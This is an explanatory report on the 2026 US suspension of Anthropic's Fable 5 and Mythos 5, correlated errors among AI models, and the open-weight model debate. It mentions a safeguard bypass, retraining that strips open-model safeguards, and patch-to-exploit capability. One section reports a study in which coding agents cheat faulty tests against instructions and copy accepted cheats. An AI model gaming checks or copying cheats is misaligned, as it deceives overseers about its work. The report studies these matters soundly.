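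The two sides describe 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model.

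The Commerce Department treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The order therefore covered foreigners living in America, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone, and they were offline by about 10 p.m. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

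### How serious the finding was

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the bypass narrow and the flaws it had exposed minor. It said that other public models could find the same flaws, and that no developer could release a new model if every such bypass led to a recall. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that the company had since tried the same tasks on several weaker models, which found the same flaws, and that even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the most worrying result.

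Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that defenders normally ask. Anthropic chose her and ran those tests itself, so neither her opinion nor the test results are independent evidence. But *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026) cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document that caused the alarm misleading, for much the same reason.

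The government had more reason to worry at the time than this suggests. Anthropic had spent two months saying that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes a security researcher, Peter Girnus, who said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". Officials then heard from a major investor, with billions of dollars at stake in Anthropic's success, that the safeguards had failed.

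David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, said the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and issued the order reluctantly after he refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

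The government had also begun to distrust Anthropic's vetting. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations to get Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the lab had quickly cut off a telecommunications company's access when the government asked.

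A short suspension can make sense even when the danger is unlikely. Suppose officials saw a 5% chance that the bypass was serious, and thought a serious one would do 100 times as much harm as a day without the models. That would justify a suspension of up to 5% × 100 = 5 days. If tests cut the chance to 0.5%, it would justify only half a day. With these invented numbers, officials were right to act on 12 June but should have ended the 18-day suspension as soon as they had checked Anthropic's evidence.

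Some critics suspected that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was a motive for the export order. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected.

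### How the order ended

Lutnick's letter was not public until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. It was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately and immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions the legal basis. Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to all foreigners and did not explain which military uses he feared. It is also doubtful that answering a prompt exports a model, because the user never receives the weights. Rozenshtein found the government's authority plausible but noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law,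 which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. A legal technology company sued the government on 23 June.

In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked twelve questions about the facts and the law. They requested the technical evidence and asked whether unrestricted models had the same abilities and who could decide to restore access.

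Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, and on 26 June the department let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 became available to everyone again the next day, while Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including those abroad.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on procedures for these and future models. He added that the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

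Anthropic's own announcement was more specific. It promised to:

- give government testers early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models
- investigate serious jailbreaks quickly and tell officials about them
- share its reports on attackers with the government before publishing them
- provide staff and a significant amount of computing power for joint research.

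The company also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also made Fable 5 refuse more harmless programming requests. It is still unclear what satisfied the department. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) could not establish what Anthropic had changed to meet officials' concerns, particularly about access by foreign nationals.

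A more lasting result may be a common scale for jailbreaks, which Anthropic began to draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first measure. Had the scale existed on 12 June, the two sides could at least have argued about the finding using the same criteria.

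### Customers and other governments

Customers could switch to Opus 4.8, provided they knew which of their systems used the suspended models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to list every tool that might call either model, including tools set to adopt the newest model automatically. It also advised them to disable or redirect those tools, record what they had done, and check whether contracts, privacy rules or industry regulations required a review of the substitute. A company with private tests, of the kind Nadella recommends, could have checked Opus 4.8 on its own work the same evening.

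The suspension probably did little practical damage because Fable 5 was so new. The MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had lost access to it, but they can't have built much on it in three days. Suspending a model that hospitals had used for a year would do far more harm.

Politicians abroad worried mainly about that possibility. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026). Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia and Singapore.

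Europe can't replace American AI quickly. Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the EU relies on other countries for over 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing. Nine days before the shutdown, the European Commission proposed tripling data centre capacity over five to seven years, but only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, suggested concentrating on smaller, more efficient models instead of trying to match the largest American ones.

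### Two suppliers under one government

The usual protection against losing a supplier is to have two. Suppose a hospital's AI supplier has a 2% chance each year of a long loss of service. If a second supplier has the same risk and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%.

That is once in 2,500 years instead of once in 50. The hospital must also be able to switch to the backup. If an untested backup has a one in ten chance of failing when needed, the yearly risk rises to about 0.24%, six times as high.

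The calculation fails if one event can stop both suppliers. Suppose half of each supplier's 2% risk comes from a government order that would cover both companies, and the other half from its own accidents. The chance of losing both is then about 1% a year, 25 times higher than if their risks were independent. A third supplier under the same government would hardly help, because the same order would stop it.

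| What the hospital relies on | Chance of losing all suppliers in a year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 2% | 18% |
| Two independent suppliers | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| Two suppliers, with a 1% risk of an order covering both | 1% | 10% |
| Three suppliers, with a 1% risk of an order covering all | 1% | 10% |
| Two suppliers under one government and an independent one abroad | 0.02% | 0.2% |

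The figures are invented, but two weeks after the Anthropic order, two White House offices also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" ability. OpenAI began with 20 partners on 26 June, and Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

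From 26 to 30 June, most customers could use neither Anthropic's newest public model nor OpenAI's. They still had Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so no hospital with contracts at both companies lost all access to AI. But an official had told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. For the most capable American models, a second American supplier therefore gives little protection against government restrictions.

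OpenAI called its decision voluntary. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company also objected to making such a process the long-term default, because the process kept the best tools from customers, cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI still had good reason to agree, since a competitor had just lost its two best models in an evening. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate (S&P Global, 2026).

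The request was still better than the order, because OpenAI had been showing officials the model's abilities since before the Anthropic shutdown and nobody lost a service they were already using. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, after less than two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). But *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports critics' concern that a system with no published criteria and no appeal lets the government choose which companies reach the market.

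A European hospital could reduce its dependence on the US government by using a supplier in another country, though that country's government might be able to cut off access too. The hospital could also run an open-weight model itself. Neither option would protect it if all its models made the same medical mistake.

### Power, resilience and accountability

The shutdown came less than five hours after Lutnick's letter. Nobody could have recalled the models if Anthropic had released their weights. If a model really were helping criminals to attack hospitals, shutting it down within hours could save lives. This is a strong argument for keeping the most dangerous models on the servers of a few companies that a government can reach.

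The same speed gave a few officials the power to impose their decision on Anthropic, its customers and every other country, none of whom had a vote. The order also sorted people by nationality instead of by risk. As Christakis points out, it covered a French specialist defending a hospital but not an American criminal.

Christakis nevertheless rejects the claim that Washington aimed a "kill switch" at Europe. Officials had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone, Americans included, and export law was the only strong tool they could use immediately. He is probably right about the motive, but foreign defenders depended on Washington either way. They had to wait longer for Mythos 5 because the department restored it to American organisations first.

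During the shutdown, customers could still use older models, but the people who had been using Mythos 5 to repair important software lost access to it. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, concluded that the decision had hurt cyber defenders while Chinese competitors gained ground. If the bypass exposed only what weaker models could already do, the shutdown added very little safety.

The case does worst on accountability. Kessler told the committee that the government had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, and that the law did not require other departments to review the order. When asked about the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government owes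 a fuller explanation of why it acted. Customers were also unlikely to be compensated, because Anthropic's commercial terms exclude liability for losses from a suspension.

Neither side in this dispute objects to the government having the power to shut down a model. Amodei had called for a power to block dangerous models only days before the government used one against his company, and Anthropic repeated on 12 June that such a power should exist, under a transparent process set out in law. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". But a law could allow an immediate shutdown and still require officials to give the company their evidence within a few days, publish a reason that doesn't help attackers, and persuade a judge before extending the order. Under such a law, Lutnick could have stopped Fable 5 just as fast on 12 June, but a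 week later he would have had to explain why weaker models that could do the same things were still on sale.

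## Experiments on whether different AI models make the same mistakes

A hospital that worries about losing its AI supplier can sign up with a second one. The second model might also protect patients from wrong answers, because the hospital could compare the two models' answers and ask a pharmacist to check any letter on which they differ. This works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

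Suppose two models each list the drugs in 1,000 discharge letters, and each gets 10% of the lists wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 10% × 10% = 1% of the letters, or 10. If the second model is wrong on 60% of the letters the first gets wrong, both are wrong on 10% × 60% = 6%, or 60 letters.

The pharmacist will still see a letter if the models give different wrong answers. If there are three equally likely wrong answers, independent models will give the same one in about a third of their 10 joint failures, so about 3 errors will go unseen. If the dependent models give the same wrong answer in 60% of their 60 joint failures, 36 errors will go unseen. The hospital therefore needs to know how often the models fail together and how often they give the same wrong answer when they do.

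### Choosing the same wrong option

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer. They used two leaderboards, which are public rankings of models tested on the same questions. On the first, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked wrong options at random. On the second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

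Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than two from different companies, by 2 percentage points on one leaderboard and 7 on the other. A shared underlying design added nearly 8 points. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Because these two models have no publicly stated connection, a customer could easily buy both and think they were independent.

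Some of this agreement may arise because some questions are harder than others. Two students who fail only the hardest questions in an exam will share many errors without copying. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed both leaderboards, allowing for each question's difficulty. (*Monoculture* here means that many decisions depend on the same or very similar algorithms.) Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

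But the researchers had to infer difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question counted as hard if most models got it wrong. When they compared only OpenAI's models, the shared errors looked like the result of hard questions, and the models seemed independent. The correlation reappeared when they added other companies' models. On the larger leaderboard, they also found groups of models whose results were correlated, and these groups roughly matched the models' developers and families.

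If every model misreads a confusing letter, a second model won't help the hospital. The remedy depends on the cause of the error. A model from another maker might avoid an error that comes from shared training, but not one that comes from illegible notes.

### When every model is wrong

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 makers on mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, so no method of choosing among their answers could get more than 94.8% right. Chen had predicted that all would fail on only about 2.3%, based on how often pairs of models failed together. Seventeen problems is a small number, and an error in the answer key would also make every model appear wrong.

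Chen gave models 79 science questions. When the questions came with a list of options, there was no question that every model got wrong, but without the options there were 10. Writing a discharge letter is more like the second test, because the model has to write the list of drugs itself instead of choosing from several.

The correlation between errors, ρ, gives a rough idea of how much a group of models is worth. It is 0 if one model's errors reveal nothing about another's, and 1 if they always err together. A group of k models with average correlation ρ is worth about

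k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes nine AI models that judged the same 1,000 items, with an average correlation of 0.391. They were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates. The correlation was 0.591 between the errors of different models and 0.906 between repeated answers from one model. By the formula, answers from thirty different models are worth 1.65 independent estimates, and thirty answers from one model are worth 1.1.

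A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that answered incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Chen found that on a hard test, the vote of three models was on average 10 points less accurate than the best of the three, because weaker models outvoted it. When the models were about equally good, a vote among three different models was on average 2.7 points more accurate than a vote among three answers from the best one.

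### Similar answers to open questions

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave models 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, such as writing a motto or a metaphor about time. Their main results cover 25 models, each of which answered every request 50 times. A program turned each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and the researchers measured how similar these lists were. A score of 1 means two lists point in the same direction.

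Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. The 50 most similar of the 1,250 answers to a request came from about eight models on average. Two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote an identical motto for a page about success and wealth. Jiang and colleagues warned that combining models may add little variety, and that people who keep reading similar answers may come to think more alike.

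Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the evidence is weaker than it looks. Two answers to the same request typically have a similarity score of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, such as that time is a river and that time is a thief. Much of the similarity therefore comes from being about the same thing, and a score of 0.8 is less remarkable than it seems when compared with the roughly 0.11 for answers to unrelated requests. A smaller effect remained, since the original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs with different ideas.

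Neither team had a reliable set of human answers for comparison. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of the metaphors about time included a river, but people have compared time to a river since ancient times.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models' open-ended answers with their errors on ten tests. Similarity in the meaning of their answers was a poor guide to which models would share wrong answers. A better guide was how much smaller a file-compression program could make two models' texts when it compressed them together, after allowing for their length and the characters they used. Under majority vote, groups of five models that differed most by this measure gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 given by groups whose models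 were just as accurate individually.

### How a more accurate tool can leave everyone worse off

The hospital can compare two answers before it acts, but employers who consider the same applicants decide separately, without comparing their decisions. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that these employers can make worse hires overall by sharing an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than their own recruiters.

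In a simple example, two firms each hire one person from the same three applicants, one excellent and two ordinary. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available on its list. Each firm's recruiter overlooks the excellent applicant 20% of the time, independently of the other recruiter. Both firms could instead buy an algorithm that overlooks the excellent applicant only 10% of the time, but it would give them the same list.

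If each firm uses its own recruiter, both overlook the excellent applicant 20% × 20% = 4% of the time, so one of the firms hires the applicant 96% of the time. If both firms use the algorithm, this falls to 90%, because the second firm repeats the first one's mistake. If only one firm uses the algorithm, that firm hires the applicant 90% of the time when it chooses first and 20% × 90% = 18% of the time when it chooses second, or 54% on average. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the excellent applicant in each case.

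| | The other firm uses its recruiter | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| The firm uses its recruiter | 48% | 44% |
| The firm uses the algorithm | 54% | 45% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it and end up with a 45% chance instead of 48%. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that such a loss can occur under fairly general conditions, even without an unusual event that makes the algorithm fail. The loss depends on how good the algorithm is. In this example, an algorithm that overlooked the excellent applicant less than 4% of the time would be better for both firms than two recruiters.

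Kim and colleagues tested the theory with 20 language models that rated 60 CVs for 30 jobs. In their simulated job market, firms were worst at hiring the strongest applicants when they all used one randomly chosen model. Firms did best with the newest models from five companies, which made more correlated errors than a random selection of models but were also more accurate. Applicants who found jobs were more likely to get one they wanted when all firms used the same model, because the same people received several offers and could choose.

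The researchers also counted the applicants whom every firm rejected. If 20 firms each interviewed a random quarter of the applicants, about 0.3% would get no interview. When the firms used different language models, about 20% got none, though some of them were probably unsuited to the job.

Later theoretical work gives less cause for concern about monoculture. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of hiring. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical paper, rejects several common objections to monoculture but accepts that different algorithms together provide more information than a single one, provided the single algorithm is no better than any of them. A much better shared algorithm may therefore be worth the loss of variety.

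### Cheating that spreads between agents

Models can also fail together because they read each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems that included a faulty test that correct code would always fail. Vaid told the agents not to write code just to pass the test and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna broke the rule 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, 94% broke it after seeing a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

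If two isolated agents each cheat 7% of the time, both cheat in about 0.5% of cases. If the second agent sees the first one's accepted cheat and copies it 94% of the time, both cheat in 7% × 94% = 6.6% of cases. Connecting the same two agents makes it about 13 times as likely that both cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running the same model. Each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, but wasn't told whether the check had accepted it. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always worked honestly. Among the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. These two figures alone don't prove that agents copied each other, but the team experiments do, because in those Vaid changed only what the agents saw.

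Catching a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. In the networks, 30% of agents were cheating after three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% when they posted warnings. In a team experiment, after a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label and 82% cheated if the check had already accepted it.

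The cheating stopped when the networks moved on to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often cheating would start and spread in ordinary use.

Using a mixture of models might slow the spread of cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid didn't test a network of different models. Vaid also cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a hospital couldn't assume that one company's models would always resist copying them.

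### Which kinds of variety would help

Adding more copies of the same model hardly protects against wrong answers, and adding models from different makers helps somewhat more. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, cites earlier work in which mixing models reduced shared failures, but reliability improved less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently. The paper warns that makers train on much of the same public text, build on the same base models and use the same tests. The study of numerical estimates found no clear difference between models of the same family and other models.

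Training models on different data and with different methods should therefore reduce shared mistakes more than getting them from different companies. This is an inference, because none of these experiments varied only the data or only the method. Researchers could test it by training one group of models that differ only in their data and another group that differ only in their method, then counting the errors shared within each group.

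The hospital may get a more independent check from something other than a language model, such as a database of drug interactions or a pharmacist who reads the notes before seeing the model's list. If it uses a second model, it should run both models on several hundred old letters, count the errors they share, and repeat the test whenever either model changes. The second model should give its answer before seeing the first one's.

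Variety is also not worth having if it lowers accuracy too much. The two dependent models at the start of this section left 36 hidden errors in 1,000 letters. A single model with a 3% error rate would leave 30, and the pharmacist would have no disagreements to sort out. A distributed future would make AI more resilient to shared mistakes if its many developers built accurate models and trained them differently, instead of all fine-tuning the same open-weight model.

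## The July 2026 letter in favour of open-weight models

An organisation that wants to own a capable model but can't afford to train one depends on others to publish model weights. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations signed a letter asking the US government not to hinder such publication. Signatories of the letter's first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, the French developer Mistral and the Linux Foundation. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) credits Microsoft with steering the effort.

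OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the first signatories, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*. OpenAI and Google later signed, as did Amazon and SpaceX, and all four appear in Microsoft's longer version of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Anthropic did not sign. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, according to Scott.

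The signatories argue that open weights let a start-up or a hospital use advanced AI without paying frontier prices for every task, and let customers keep what they have taught a model. They also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Their main requests were:

- more computing power for start-ups and researchers
- investment in shared datasets, tools and tests
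- no premature restrictions on open models
- narrow laws against unlawfully copying closed models, without limits on distillation in general.

Most of the signatories stand to gain if Chinese open-weight models stay available. Forlini (2026) points out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and that companies like Replit, which build products on other people's models, want cheap ones. OpenAI may fear a government that decides which models a company can offer. The delivery company DoorDash, which signed the longer version, uses a Chinese open-weight model itself. But a few signatories arguably had something to lose. Mistral and the American developer Reflection release their own open-weight models, so a ban on Chinese ones would remove some of their toughest competitors.

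### The ban that Washington considered

A possible ban on Chinese models was the immediate issue, although the signatories did not mention China. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones, and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Within days the US administration was reportedly again considering a ban, because of worries about cyberattacks. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, noted that a ban would be almost impossible to enforce once people could download the weights.

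Officials also considered milder measures, including limits on government purchases, security warnings and the Commerce Department's Entity List, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises an Axios report. American companies need a licence to export controlled technology to a company on that list. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms in June, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

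Listing a developer would not by itself keep its models out of the country. The Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, was already on the list when it published the weights of its GLM-5.3 model in late summer, and Americans could still download them.

By late November the US government had not banned Chinese models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes a narrower response in October that combined bans on government purchases, support for American alternatives and technical defences against distillation. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report of 20 November, says officials were discussing a rule that would make companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

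The government's pre-release reviews of advanced models also excluded open-weight models, according to the Japanese outlet クラウド Watch's *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026). Officials could therefore examine closed models, which their developers can switch off, but couldn't examine the open-weight models that nobody can switch off.

Even Anthropic opposed a ban. Forlini reports that Amodei called it protectionist and ineffective. He would rather limit chip exports to China, stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, and test all powerful models, open or closed. Unlike the signatories, he doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

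### What comes with the weights

A hospital that downloads an open-weight model gets very large files containing the weights and a description of how to connect them. It can run the model, fine-tune it and inspect it, for example by recording which internal numbers change when a letter mentions a drug allergy. But billions of numbers are hard to interpret, so in practice the hospital would inspect the model mostly by testing it.

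The download usually doesn't include the training data. If the model keeps confusing two drugs, the hospital can't look up which documents caused the mistake, or remove them and retrain the model. The hospital also doesn't get the developer's failed experiments, engineers or chips.

A rough calculation shows how much the chips matter. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations. Suppose the hospital has eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. Together they do 3.2 × 10¹⁵ a second, so repeating the training would take

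5.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3.2 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.8 billion seconds, or about 57 years.

The hospital can change the model it has in an afternoon, but it can't build the next one.

### The gap and the users

How much an organisation gives up by using open-weight models depends on how far those models are behind the frontier. Epoch AI tracks this gap in *Open-weight models*. Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), track it too. CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* in 2026.

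| Who measured it | What they tested | How far open weights were behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability of the best open-weight models since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2's ability in cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2's ability in cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
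| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3's ability in cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month general gap, which predates Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on its index. UK AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months in cybersecurity for most of 2025, so by its tests open models had been catching up.

Lambert (2026) warns in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number hides which abilities the models lack. CAISI, for example, found that one model was six months behind in general but four months behind in cybersecurity. Measuring the gap in months is also misleading when progress speeds up. If frontier models improve twice as fast as before, as METR estimated for Anthropic's models, an open model that stays six months behind will be twice as far behind in ability.

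Open-weight models are nevertheless popular. Reuters reports that the three most-used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many models, were Chinese. Developers have made more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face from Alibaba's Qwen, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress. Airbnb's customer service agent uses Qwen. The news and information company Thomson Reuters runs a heavily retrained version on its own machines, and even a US government website has used an Alibaba model.

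Nobody knows the total. OpenRouter's customers choose to shop around, so they probably use more cheap models than large companies do. But marketplaces don't count models that companies run on their own machines. Two committees of the House of Representatives studied the subject for seven months, and the resulting report by the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) concluded that use was widespread but hard to track.

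### A release can't be recalled

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone within hours of the government's order. Z.ai could not do that with GLM-5.3. If 10,000 people had downloaded a dangerous model and 99% of them deleted it, 100 copies would remain, and anyone who had one could make more. The signatories admit that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that altered versions are hard to trace.

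The safeguards can also be removed, because anyone with a copy of the model can retrain it. The House committees estimate that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards takes a few thousand dollars of computing. Some models refuse few requests even before retraining. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during testing.

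In September 2026 an American developer reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April. The committees conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months is not very different, but the exact gap matters less than what a model six months behind can now do.

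The committees also describe attacks on several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a freely available Chinese AI tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This is evidence that criminals use open models, but it doesn't show that the attacks would have failed without one.

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and vetted security firms helped with the testing. It then released the weights under a licence with almost no restrictions, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. Two weeks is long enough to find some problems in a model, but far too short for the world to repair its software.

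On 17 August, about three weeks after OpenAI joined the signatories, its president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with hacking skills close to the best available. OpenAI can hold both views only by accepting that some models should stay closed, and the signatories never say which ones.

### What one more release adds

Deciding which models to keep closed requires a test of how much harm a release would do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test of *marginal risk*, the danger an open model adds to that already posed by closed models, search engines and other tools. The test has six steps: name the threat, describe the risk without open models, describe the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, assess how easily people could defend against that added risk, and state what remains uncertain.

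The marginal risk of releasing a new open-weight model that writes fraudulent emails is small. Criminals have written such emails for decades, and dozens of downloadable models already write fluent ones. Spam filters and a bank's rule of confirming payments by telephone work regardless of who or what wrote the message. As an invented example, if 1,000 emails from an older model would fool 30 people and 1,000 from the new one would fool 31, the release would add one victim per thousand emails, so keeping the model closed would barely help.

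GLM-5.3 gives a very different result for attacks that use a published repair as a guide to the flaw.

1. The threat is an attack in the days between the publication of a repair and its arrival on people's machines.
2. Without open models, criminals needed rare expertise or a powerful closed model. OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before they can use the models best suited to such work.
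3. Automatic updates are the main defence, and they take time to reach users.
4. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published repairs for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.
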